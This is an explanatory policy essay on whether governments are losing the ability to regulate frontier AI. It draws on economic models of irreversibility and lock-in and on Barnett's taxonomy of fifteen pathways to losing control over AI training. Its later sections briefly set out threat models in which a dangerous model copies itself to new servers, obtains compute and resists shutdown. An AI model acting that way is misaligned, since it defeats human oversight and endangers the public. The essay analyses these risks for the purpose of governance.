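# Is the Window for Regulating Frontier AI Closing?

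## What it means for a regulatory window to close

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few laws address these models directly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers publish their policies on catastrophic risks, and a Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act asks for more detailed documents, some of which go to a regulator. The United States has no federal equivalent. Some people say the window for regulation is closing, meaning that the spread of chips, techniques and copied models is taking away governments' ability to impose much stronger rules if they later want them.

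A regulatory window is the period in which a government could still impose a given measure, make it work and bear its cost. Each measure has its own window, so it can be too late for one and early for another, even at the same time and for the same company. For example, a government that cannot retrieve a published model can still require the next developer to report its accidents.

### Why nobody can recall a copied model

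A developer trains a model by having computers process vast quantities of data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. For practical purposes, the weights are the model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model or modify it, for instance by training it further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Running a finished model is called inference.

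Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) to train and can then run on only a few. Officials can find a data centre with 100,000 chips by its buildings and power supply, but a few chips are harder to find because they fit in a cupboard.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models but keep the weights on servers they control. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek each released a new one within about three weeks in April 2026, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

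Released model weights are harder to recall than a car, which is a single object with a registered owner. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Keeping a model private reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves more copies along the way. A company that deleted a dangerous model in good faith would therefore have no way to prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

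### Technical, institutional and political windows

The technical question is whether a measure would achieve its purpose if someone seriously enforced it. The answer depends on physical facts. Inspectors could still check compliance with a limit on large training runs, because relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power and a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end chips. If chips spread widely enough, inspectors could no longer do this, however determined the government was.

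An effective measure also needs an agency to run it. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) shows how unprepared the US government is by comparing the budget of its testing centre for AI models, about $10 million a year, with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The comparison slightly overstates the gap, since drug regulators deal with a whole industry's products and the testing centre with a handful of developers. Money is also only part of the problem, because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers take years, as *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) stresses. If a government starts late, the technical window may close before its agency is ready.

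Someone then has to adopt the measure, and the political window for doing so can shift within weeks. In mid-September 2026, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that federal consensus was almost unimaginable that year. Three days later, in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Senator Mark Warner saw an opening to pass safety standards before the new Congress takes its seats in January 2027. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that no new laws had passed by 2 December, eleven weeks after the head of Anthropic first called for the industry to slow down. Political scientists who follow John Kingdon use "policy window" only for this political kind of opening, which can reopen after it closes, whereas a technical window often cannot.

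Political action also tends to come late. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) notes that Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, five years after the crash that prompted it, and that federal oversight of coal dust began in 1969, about a century after doctors identified black lung. If AI follows that pattern, voters and legislators will be most willing to act after a disaster, when the technical means of regulating it may be gone. Acting earlier means acting with less knowledge, a trade-off known as the Collingridge dilemma.

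### Dearer, unworkable, irreversible

"Too late" has degrees, and people who use the phrase seldom say which they mean.

In the mildest case, a measure still works but requires a greater sacrifice than it would have earlier. According to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. Each such contract makes a pause more expensive, though a government could still order one. Barnett gives a technical example in which states stop trusting the devices that monitor chips. They could still enforce a limit by switching the chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the use of the safe models too.

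A measure becomes unworkable when it no longer achieves its purpose as the government adopted it. A legal limit on large training runs does little once developers can reach the same capability with small ones. Officials may be able to repair the measure by lowering the limit or collecting chips they had overlooked, but doing so would intrude on many more people.

A step is irreversible if no later action can restore the option it removed, however strong the political will. The point of no return is the moment when this becomes true. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example, because thousands of people may have downloaded them by the time anyone objects.

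Barnett grades fifteen developments that would weaken a government's ability to regulate AI by how hard they would be to undo. He marks four as reversible, including the growing influence of AI companies, six as difficult to reverse, and five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. These are one researcher's judgements, and he concedes that nobody knows where the thresholds lie. He did not regard the models that existed when he wrote as catastrophically dangerous, so developers have irreversibly released many models without yet causing the loss he is worried about.

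Acting late also removes the moderate options. A Lawfare article about Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, warned that similar surprises in the future could leave policymakers with no choice but to crack down or, in some cases, accept the model's place in society.

### Seven measures and what each depends on

The measures under discussion run from publishing a document to stopping development. They rest on very different conditions.

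| Measure | What it involves | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish how they manage serious risks | Identifiable developers within reach of the law |
| Incident reporting | Developers tell an agency when something has gone wrong | Developers who notice incidents; an agency able to act on the reports |
| Audits | Outsiders check a developer's claims | Competent, independent auditors with access to models and records |
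| Licensing | No training or release without permission | Tests that separate safe from unsafe models; a well-staffed agency with power to refuse |
| Compute thresholds | Duties or prohibitions apply above a set amount of training compute | Dangerous models that still require large, visible clusters; a figure that officials keep up to date |
| Recall of a model | The developer withdraws a model already in use | Every copy in hands that the state can reach |
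| Halt to training | Nobody trains beyond a set limit | Monitored chips, limits on some research, and checks that rival states accept |

Chip smuggling and copied weights don't much weaken the measures at the top of the table. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock favour such rules and have reason to make them sound easy, but the companies did not object to the basic idea. The obstacle to disclosure is political. Incident reporting is nearly as undemanding, but Warner has pointed out that it happens only after the event. That delay is tolerable when engineers can repair a break-in, but it makes reporting useless against harm that nobody can undo.

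Audits and licences depend more on institutions. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), endorsed two California bills that would designate qualified assessors and register AI auditors, which suggests that much of the profession does not exist yet. Licensing requires more than auditing does, because an official who refuses a licence needs a test that distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one. Barnett, who wants strong controls, admits that researchers cannot yet translate benchmark scores into levels of risk. A full licensing system could therefore be premature today, though preparations for one may already be late.

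Compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and lawmakers like it because they can quantify it before anyone knows what the model can do. But the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls every year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100 times the compute that an unmonitored cluster can supply. A statute based on a compute threshold would remain useful until the cluster could train such a model. That would happen after a little over four years if the requirement fell threefold a year (3 to the power 4.2 is about 100), or after about thirteen months if it fell sixtyfold.

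A threshold in dollars can also become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the gap between DeepSeek's costs and the threshold is smaller than it looks. Winter and Bullock still sensibly conclude that an agency should set the definition and revise it.

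Recall has already been tried. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by disabling both for all customers, as Hendrix reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026). The *Common Dreams* writer says that no American authority has the legal power to halt frontier AI. That is a fair description of statutes written for the purpose, but the June order achieved much the same result under export-control law. It worked because Anthropic controlled the servers the models ran on. A similar order to DeepSeek would not withdraw the copies of its V4 models that people have already downloaded.

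The strictness of a measure is a poor guide to how soon its window closes. A halt to training is the strictest measure, and it needs nearly everything the lighter ones need, plus China's cooperation. But it may remain possible when a recall is not, because it targets large clusters of chips and doesn't require finding every copy of a model.

### Who says the window is closing, and what they stand to gain

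People who say the window is closing mean different things by it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, means the technical ability to restrain training, which he wants governments to preserve by tracking chips now. Lehane means the chance to set up lasting safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions responsible for it, and he wants Congress to act before it adjourns. Kornbluh, who writes the newsletter *AI Accountability Project*, thinks democracy can still prevail if legislators write firm duties and deadlines into statute instead of leaving them to slow agencies.

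A Politico article in June 2026 raised the possibility that the window has already closed. In *'It's a hurricane warning'*, Nickel and Miller (2026) reported that guardrails might come too late because China could match the new American models within six to twelve months at most. Six months from publication would be December 2026. Their concern was how long the United States would keep its lead, but a law on disclosure or audits would remain in force after that lead ended.

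In his September Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei (2026) insisted that it was not too late and called for a body with the power to review models and shut them down. Citing unnamed insiders, he also expected the danger to rise sharply early in 2027, which left only a few months to act before then.

Winter and Bullock, both of LawAI, want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise and information but avoid heavy rules for now. By their summary, which they disagree with, the libertarian writer Adam Thierer would leave matters to the market, with existing law and voluntary standards as the backstop. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* makes the economic case more bluntly, arguing that a bureaucratic approach to safety could imperil trillions of dollars in near-term investment. People who hold this view would see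 no loss if the window closed on bad rules.

Many of these speakers have a stake in the answer. Lehane speaks for a company that the rules would bind, and the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) connects the two firms' warnings with their planned stock-market listings and the midterm elections. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' pleas "a bit of a Trojan horse", a remark that TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* covers. Opponents of new rules have interests too. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, told Politico that existing cyber law probably suffices. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) quotes that interview with approval. Barnett's stake is intellectual, since he had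 already co-written a paper on the technical requirements for a halt.

A claim can be true even if the person making it has an interest in the outcome, and the text of a bill can settle one point in dispute. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of small custom models cannot. Lehane says the duties should fall only on the few frontier laboratories. A bill limited to those laboratories would avoid most of Sacks's objection, but it would also not cover the smaller downloadable models that safety advocates worry about.

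## What theory says about acting early or late

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

David Collingridge set out the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know what needs changing, and by the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

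His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the harms are clear, but changing the car means changing the many other technologies that developed around it.

Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, because nobody can predict the social effects of a new technology well enough. He looked instead for ways to keep control inexpensive. He recommended decisions that let people discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. If they can't tell in advance what a correction would cost, he thought they should choose options with low fixed costs, since they lose less when those fail. He also recommended keeping several alternatives available so that society doesn't come to depend on one.

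Collingridge also listed features that make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. The data centres that train frontier models have all four. A finished model published for download has none of them, yet nobody can recall it, so a regulator who relied on the list would overlook it.

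Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identified a weakness in Collingridge's remedy. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and Collingridge gave no way of deciding how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew to look for it. To justify the expense, a planner needs some forecast of how serious the mistakes will be, and Collingridge said planners could not have one. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees. He would have developers keep some correctable options among those they pursue, without insisting that every option be correctable. His view fits AI better than an assumption of total ignorance does. Developers cannot predict everything the next model will do, but they already know that some models are very good at finding software flaws.

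Genus and Stirling admire Collingridge's work but find two gaps in it. His preference for small steps fits poorly with problems that call for fast and sweeping action, such as climate change. He also wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how they could prevail against powerful firms. The second gap is more of a problem for frontier AI, because the firms that a government would regulate also know the most about the models.

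Even a government that knows what is wrong can act too slowly. Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can adapt the law to it. Winter and Bullock add that people find exponential growth hard to take seriously. Their example is the International Energy Agency, which for more than a decade kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry went on growing by roughly 25 per cent a year, a rate that makes an industry about nine times as large in ten years.

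The pacing problem seems to be a reason to legislate early. But Winter and Bullock also warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. Rules can become entrenched much as technologies do, so a government that adopts the wrong rule early may struggle to get rid of it.

### How a few early choices can settle the outcome

The economist Brian Arthur showed how entrenchment can happen even when every individual chooses sensibly. He circulated his model as a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983), and published it in the *Economic Journal* in 1989.

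In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes an immediate, permanent choice between them. Half of the adopters, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Each person's payoff also rises with the number of people who have already chosen the same technology. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives two reasons for such increasing returns. Producers learn to make a product better or more cheaply as they make more of it, and users gain when others use the same standard.

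Suppose that the technology a person prefers pays 10, the other pays 5, and each earlier adopter adds 2 to the payoff of the technology they chose. One possible run goes like this:

| Adopter | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 16 | 7 | A | 3 |
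| 6 | S | 13 | 12 | A | 4 |

The sixth adopter prefers B but chooses A, because A's lead of three is worth 6, more than the natural preference of 5. Every later adopter also chooses A. If S-types had outnumbered R-types by three at the start, B would have won the market.

Until one side leads by three, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one at random. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this case with the standard formula for a gambler who bets on coin tosses until he reaches a target or goes broke. The formula gives A an even chance at the start and a two-in-three chance if the first adopter chooses it. The contest is decided after nine adopters on average, no matter how many follow.

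The better technology can lose. If 60 per cent of adopters preferred A, the average person would be better off in a world that had settled on A, but B would still win about 23 per cent of the time. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that the usual belief that markets choose the best technology holds only in some circumstances.

In the same example, if a government prefers B, the subsidy it needs rises with every adopter. When the sixth adopter arrives, a subsidy of just over 1 is enough to make that person choose B. If nobody intervenes and the sixteenth adopter is also an S-type, the subsidy has to exceed 21, because A's lead has grown to thirteen. An R-type would need more than 31. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) accordingly described such outcomes as hard to change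 with standard taxes or subsidies, although in this example a large enough subsidy would always work.

All this depends on increasing returns. If each adoption made a technology less attractive, the leader would lose its appeal, the two technologies would share the market, and early accidents would average out. Arthur's example of such a technology is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out.

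Arthur also assumed that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and that adopters cannot wait. Neither assumption holds for frontier AI, where a few companies own the leading models and can cut prices to attract users. Customers who subscribe to an AI model monthly can also leave more easily than Arthur's adopters could. Arthur's model therefore applies better to standards and infrastructure built around AI than to the choice between chatbots.

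### What waiting is worth

Unlike Arthur's adopters, a regulator often has reason to expect better information later, which can make waiting valuable. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that someone who takes an irreversible step when more information is on its way gives up option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. An ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves this value out.

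In this example, a government decides whether a developer may release a model. Release earns 10 in each of two periods if the model is safe. With probability 0.2 the model proves dangerous. It then earns nothing in the second period, and it causes damage of 100 unless the developer can withdraw it. By the end of the first period, everyone knows whether the model is dangerous. In the last two rows of the table, the government allows release under a safety rule that costs 6 per period and prevents the damage.

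| Choice | Period one | Expected value in period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release that nobody can reverse | 10 | 8 − 20 = −12 | −2 |
| Wait one period, then release if safe | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Release that the developer can withdraw | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Release under a permanent rule | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Release under a rule that ends if the model is safe | 4 | 8 + 0.8 = 8.8 | 12.8 |

If p is the probability of danger, irrevocable release has an expected value of 20 − 110p and waiting has one of 10 − 10p. Waiting is therefore better whenever p exceeds 0.1, and when p is 0.2 it is better by 10. But the expected value of irrevocable release stays positive until p reaches about 0.18, so an official who asked only whether the expected benefits exceeded the expected harms would sometimes approve a release when waiting was better. If p is 0.15, for example, releasing at once is worth 3.5 and waiting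 is worth 8.5.

A release that the developer can withdraw is better still, because nobody has to give up the first period's earnings. In this example, the ability to withdraw is worth 20, the full expected damage. This puts numbers on Collingridge's case for correctable technologies and answers part of Croy's objection. Anyone willing to put figures on the danger can calculate how much is worth spending on correctability.

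Waiting helps only if people learn enough in the meantime to justify the delay. Suppose the government relies on a test that never fails a safe model but catches only some dangerous ones. If the test catches 90 per cent of them, waiting and releasing the model only if it passes has a value of 6. At 60 per cent the value falls to zero, and below that the government would do better to refuse release altogether.

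Rivals can also take away the benefit of waiting. If a foreign company would release an equally dangerous model anyway, a country that waits loses the first period's earnings and still suffers the expected damage of 20. Waiting is then worth −12, less than releasing. Winter and Bullock doubt for this reason that restrictions in democracies would make catastrophe less likely, since research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

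### A permanent rule also closes off options

Option value, which people usually cite as a reason for caution, also counts against making a rule irreversible. In the example, the permanent rule is worth 8, far more than an irrevocable release without it. But there is an 80 per cent chance that the model is safe, in which case the country keeps giving up 6 for protection it doesn't need. A rule that lapsed on proof of safety would be worth 12.8, so the government destroys 4.8 of option value by making the rule permanent.

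If the probability of the danger were below about 11 per cent, the permanent rule would be worse than an irrevocable release with no rule. So the argument from irreversibility supports early rules that governments can easily revise, such as those with an expiry date, and weighs against permanent ones. How strongly it does so depends on whether legislatures would actually revise the rules. If lawmakers are deadlocked when an expiry date arrives, a useful rule can lapse as easily as a useless one.

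Winter and Bullock propose that governments build expertise first and leave heavy rules for later, to avoid both kinds of irreversible mistake. They argue that even if the money for a given measure had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, the remaining chance of improving the outcome would justify the expense many times over. That is reasonable for staff and testing laboratories, which a government can cut later. But building expertise first helps less if a developer publishes a model's weights before the new agency is ready, because the agency can't recall them afterwards.

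### How slowly to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), models how fast an economy should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the danger, which a model with only two periods can't show. They developed the model with generative AI in mind.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an economy has many sectors, and each can stay with an old technology or move to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as mass disinformation or cyberattacks that disrupt production. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and they will continue to suffer more damage the more capable the technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example, since it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even after it becomes clear that the models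 harm learning.

Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming. If people start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and that it would take 20 years on average to arrive, their estimate of that chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and about 3 per cent after 40.

A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should move a sector to the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss. When both technologies suit every sector equally well, as in the authors' numerical example, the condition is

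Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of those outputs. The term μλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. In it, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly rate of arrival, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket adds up what a trapped sector loses from then on, where δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

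Adoption should therefore be gradual, beginning in the sectors where the potential damage is smallest and extending to the rest as confidence grows. It typically starts slowly and speeds up later. In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the future is discounted at 4 per cent, damage is one to five times a sector's output, and there is an even chance of being unable to switch back. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. Under the condition above, those figures delay adoption by about 18 years even in the least dangerous sector.

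The most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. At 3.8 per cent growth, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster also does more damage when it goes wrong, and its benefits lie so far in the future that a few years' delay hardly reduces them. But the size of the effect depends a good deal on the chosen discount rate. The formula divides future damage by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which is 1.4 percentage points in the slower case and only 0.2 in the faster one. This difference alone gives the damage seven times as much weight, so the 60-year figure is best read as an illustration.

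The result also holds only if the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies quicker adoption instead. If nobody knows which case applies, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay. This supports caution about the most dangerous uses of AI but only weakly supports slowing all uses.

Private firms move too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt the technology in the wrong order across sectors. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the harms. A single tax on all sectors can delay adoption but not change its order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider banning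 the technology's use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and letting firms choose freely elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Lensman model the use of AI across an economy, so their results don't cover when a company should stop training larger AI models or whether it may publish one. They leave out rival countries and assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use AI. They acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use AI safely, which would favour trying it in a few sectors first, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

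### When people learn by using the technology

Developers learn much of what they know about their models by watching people use them, so waiting alone may not teach enough. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a regulator who can run an experiment. They found that a tax equal to the expected harm fails, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. In their solution, the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it. A trial therefore requires that the company can limit access to the model and withdraw it, which is possible if the model runs on the company's own servers but not if the company publishes the weights.

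*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning, so people learn about the danger as a technology is scaled up and also as time passes. A firm chooses how far to scale up in each period and can never scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society does if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad.

The best policy they found is a limit on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator raises later limits after good news and can stop further growth after bad news. It sets each limit where it would stop if it were running the technology itself with only the public information. The firm can't exceed the limit, but it may choose to go slower, perhaps because it has learned something worrying, and that does society no harm. In their model, this policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever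 the firm privately knows or wants.

The adjustable limit also solves a credibility problem. A regulator may announce a strict policy and later have good reason to abandon it, and a firm that expects this will act accordingly. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that, among the policies with the best guarantee, the adjustable limit is the only one the regulator would always still want to follow later. Their proof covers only the regulator's incentives within the model, so it doesn't account for an election that changes control of the legislature or a company that lobbies against the next limit.

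For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a cap on training compute or deployment that an agency revised regularly, not a threshold fixed in statute. The agency would need to be able to see how far each firm had scaled up and stop it from going further, and people fear governments are losing that ability. Where an agency still has it, the model gives a reason to slow down before anyone has proved that the technology is dangerous, because going slowly preserves the option of stopping.

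Koh and Sanguanmoo cite work by other economists, Trammell and Aschenbrenner and, separately, Jones, in which limited deployment of a dangerous technology might be the best choice even though everyone knows the risks. In Jones's model, which Acemoglu and Lensman summarise, AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether to use it depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and whether there is a limit to how much better off more consumption can make them.

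### The size and reversibility of the harms

The formulas' advice about timing depends on beliefs about harm, which have to come from elsewhere. In the two-period example, the government should wait whenever the probability of danger multiplied by the damage exceeds 10, the amount it loses by waiting. If the damage is 1,000 instead of 100, any probability above 1 per cent justifies waiting. If the damage is 20, the probability has to exceed 50 per cent. Two officials who accept the same reasoning can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one expects a year of damaging cyberattacks and the other fears human extinction.

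Some scholars treat extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny probability of it would justify almost any precaution. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of AI could be just as large, since a powerful system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both the loss and the benefits are infinite, the calculation can't show which is greater. Acemoglu and Lensman model less extreme disasters, and acknowledge that even for these the parameters are very uncertain.

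Reversibility is also a matter of degree. If an order to withdraw a dangerous model succeeded half the time, release in the two-period example would be worth 8, the same as waiting. Release would be better than waiting only if such orders succeeded more often than that. They are likely to succeed when a model runs only on its developer's servers, but their chance of success is close to zero once the weights are published. Even a complete withdrawal can't undo damage that has already happened, so success also depends on how soon someone notices that the model is dangerous.

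## How governments could lose the power to restrain AI

Barnett has made the most detailed attempt to list the ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, in a paper he presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. He wants major governments to remain able to impose sufficient restrictions if they come to believe that further frontier development poses unacceptable risks, but he doesn't ask them to impose those restrictions now.

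Some of Barnett's opponents share that aim. The philosopher William MacAskill disputes much of what Barnett's institute says about extinction, but he called the option to slow AI development "extremely valuable" in a comment on the forum post *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies*.

### The regime he has in mind

Barnett assumes a regime like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on the scale of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

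To enforce the cap, governments would locate the world's AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running nonstop at 10^15 operations a second each, they would take about two years to reach the prohibited level. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that could defeat the cap, and let rivals check that they were complying.

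The cap stands in for a direct ban on dangerous AI, because inspectors can at least recognise a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a direct ban is intractable for now because people understand the dangers too poorly to define what to ban.

### Fifteen pathways in four groups

Barnett sorts the ways of losing this option into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

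| Group | Pathway | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments cannot track existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Governments cannot track new chip production | Difficult |
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Thresholds | Distributed training improves | Difficult |
| Thresholds | Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | New methods, or longer inference, replace training compute | Almost impossible |
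| Thresholds | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Such a model gets out | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone releases models that can survive on their own | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Reversible |
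| Politics | States refuse international verification | Reversible |
| Politics | Nobody deters or punishes violations | Reversible |
| Politics | Geopolitics shifts | Difficult |

Smuggled chips are hard to find because they leave no formal records. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips beforehand. Each state would have to convince its rivals that it was hiding nothing, even in military data centres that it doesn't want foreigners to enter. New production is easier to track because few factories make advanced chips.

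The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues are more optimistic about finding existing chips. Their *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, they estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Barnett would reply that the absolute number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. For every ten million chips in the world, 150,000 would remain untraced, more than a frontier training run may need. The owners would still have to gather them in one place without anyone noticing, or train across many sites.

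A cap on training compute works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the cap are harmless. Distributed training undermines the first condition because developers can spread the work across many smaller clusters. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. But a lower size limit would affect many more people, and competent adversaries might evade detection by the providers. Better algorithms undermine both conditions because they reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If someone could train one on a single consumer graphics chip, controlling compute would be hopeless.

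Restraint that lasted more than a few months would therefore probably need limits on research too. Governments might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme that recruited them might attract attention. Monitoring researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research.

The five political pathways are reasons governments might not act even if they could. People may come to rely on AI at work and in their personal lives, investors may stake large sums on continued progress, and companies may use their own models to persuade the public. A war between the United States and China would rule out the negotiations. But Barnett rates three of the five pathways as reversible, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites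 under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust.

### Why training is easier to restrain than use

The third group contains only outcomes that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. He defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, as any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, could substantially help to develop a model that would, or could do either after modification.

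He thinks existing models fall short of this, so his regime does not restrict inference. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also need to control its use. They would have to recognise forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, while the chips were doing it, or verify that the chips ran only approved models. They would have to do this on every cluster large enough to run the model. A few chips can run a frontier model, so the exemption for small clusters, which makes the regime bearable for ordinary users, would become a serious gap.

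A model that could do AI research would make matters worse. Someone could run it on unmonitored chips to find better algorithms, and so weaken the cap without exceeding it.

Deleting the model wouldn't restore the earlier position, because nobody could verify that every copy was gone. Even tamper-proof logs of the training run wouldn't prove that, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct weights from the hardware's physical signals. The developer has the best access to that hardware and may want to keep a hidden copy. Surveillance that began after training would also miss any earlier theft. Barnett concludes that creating such a model should trigger, at a minimum, monitoring of the developer's inference and a watch for stolen weights.

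In the most extreme case, a dangerous model could obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and a shutdown of the global internet as countermeasures, but even those might fail.

### How one failure leads to another

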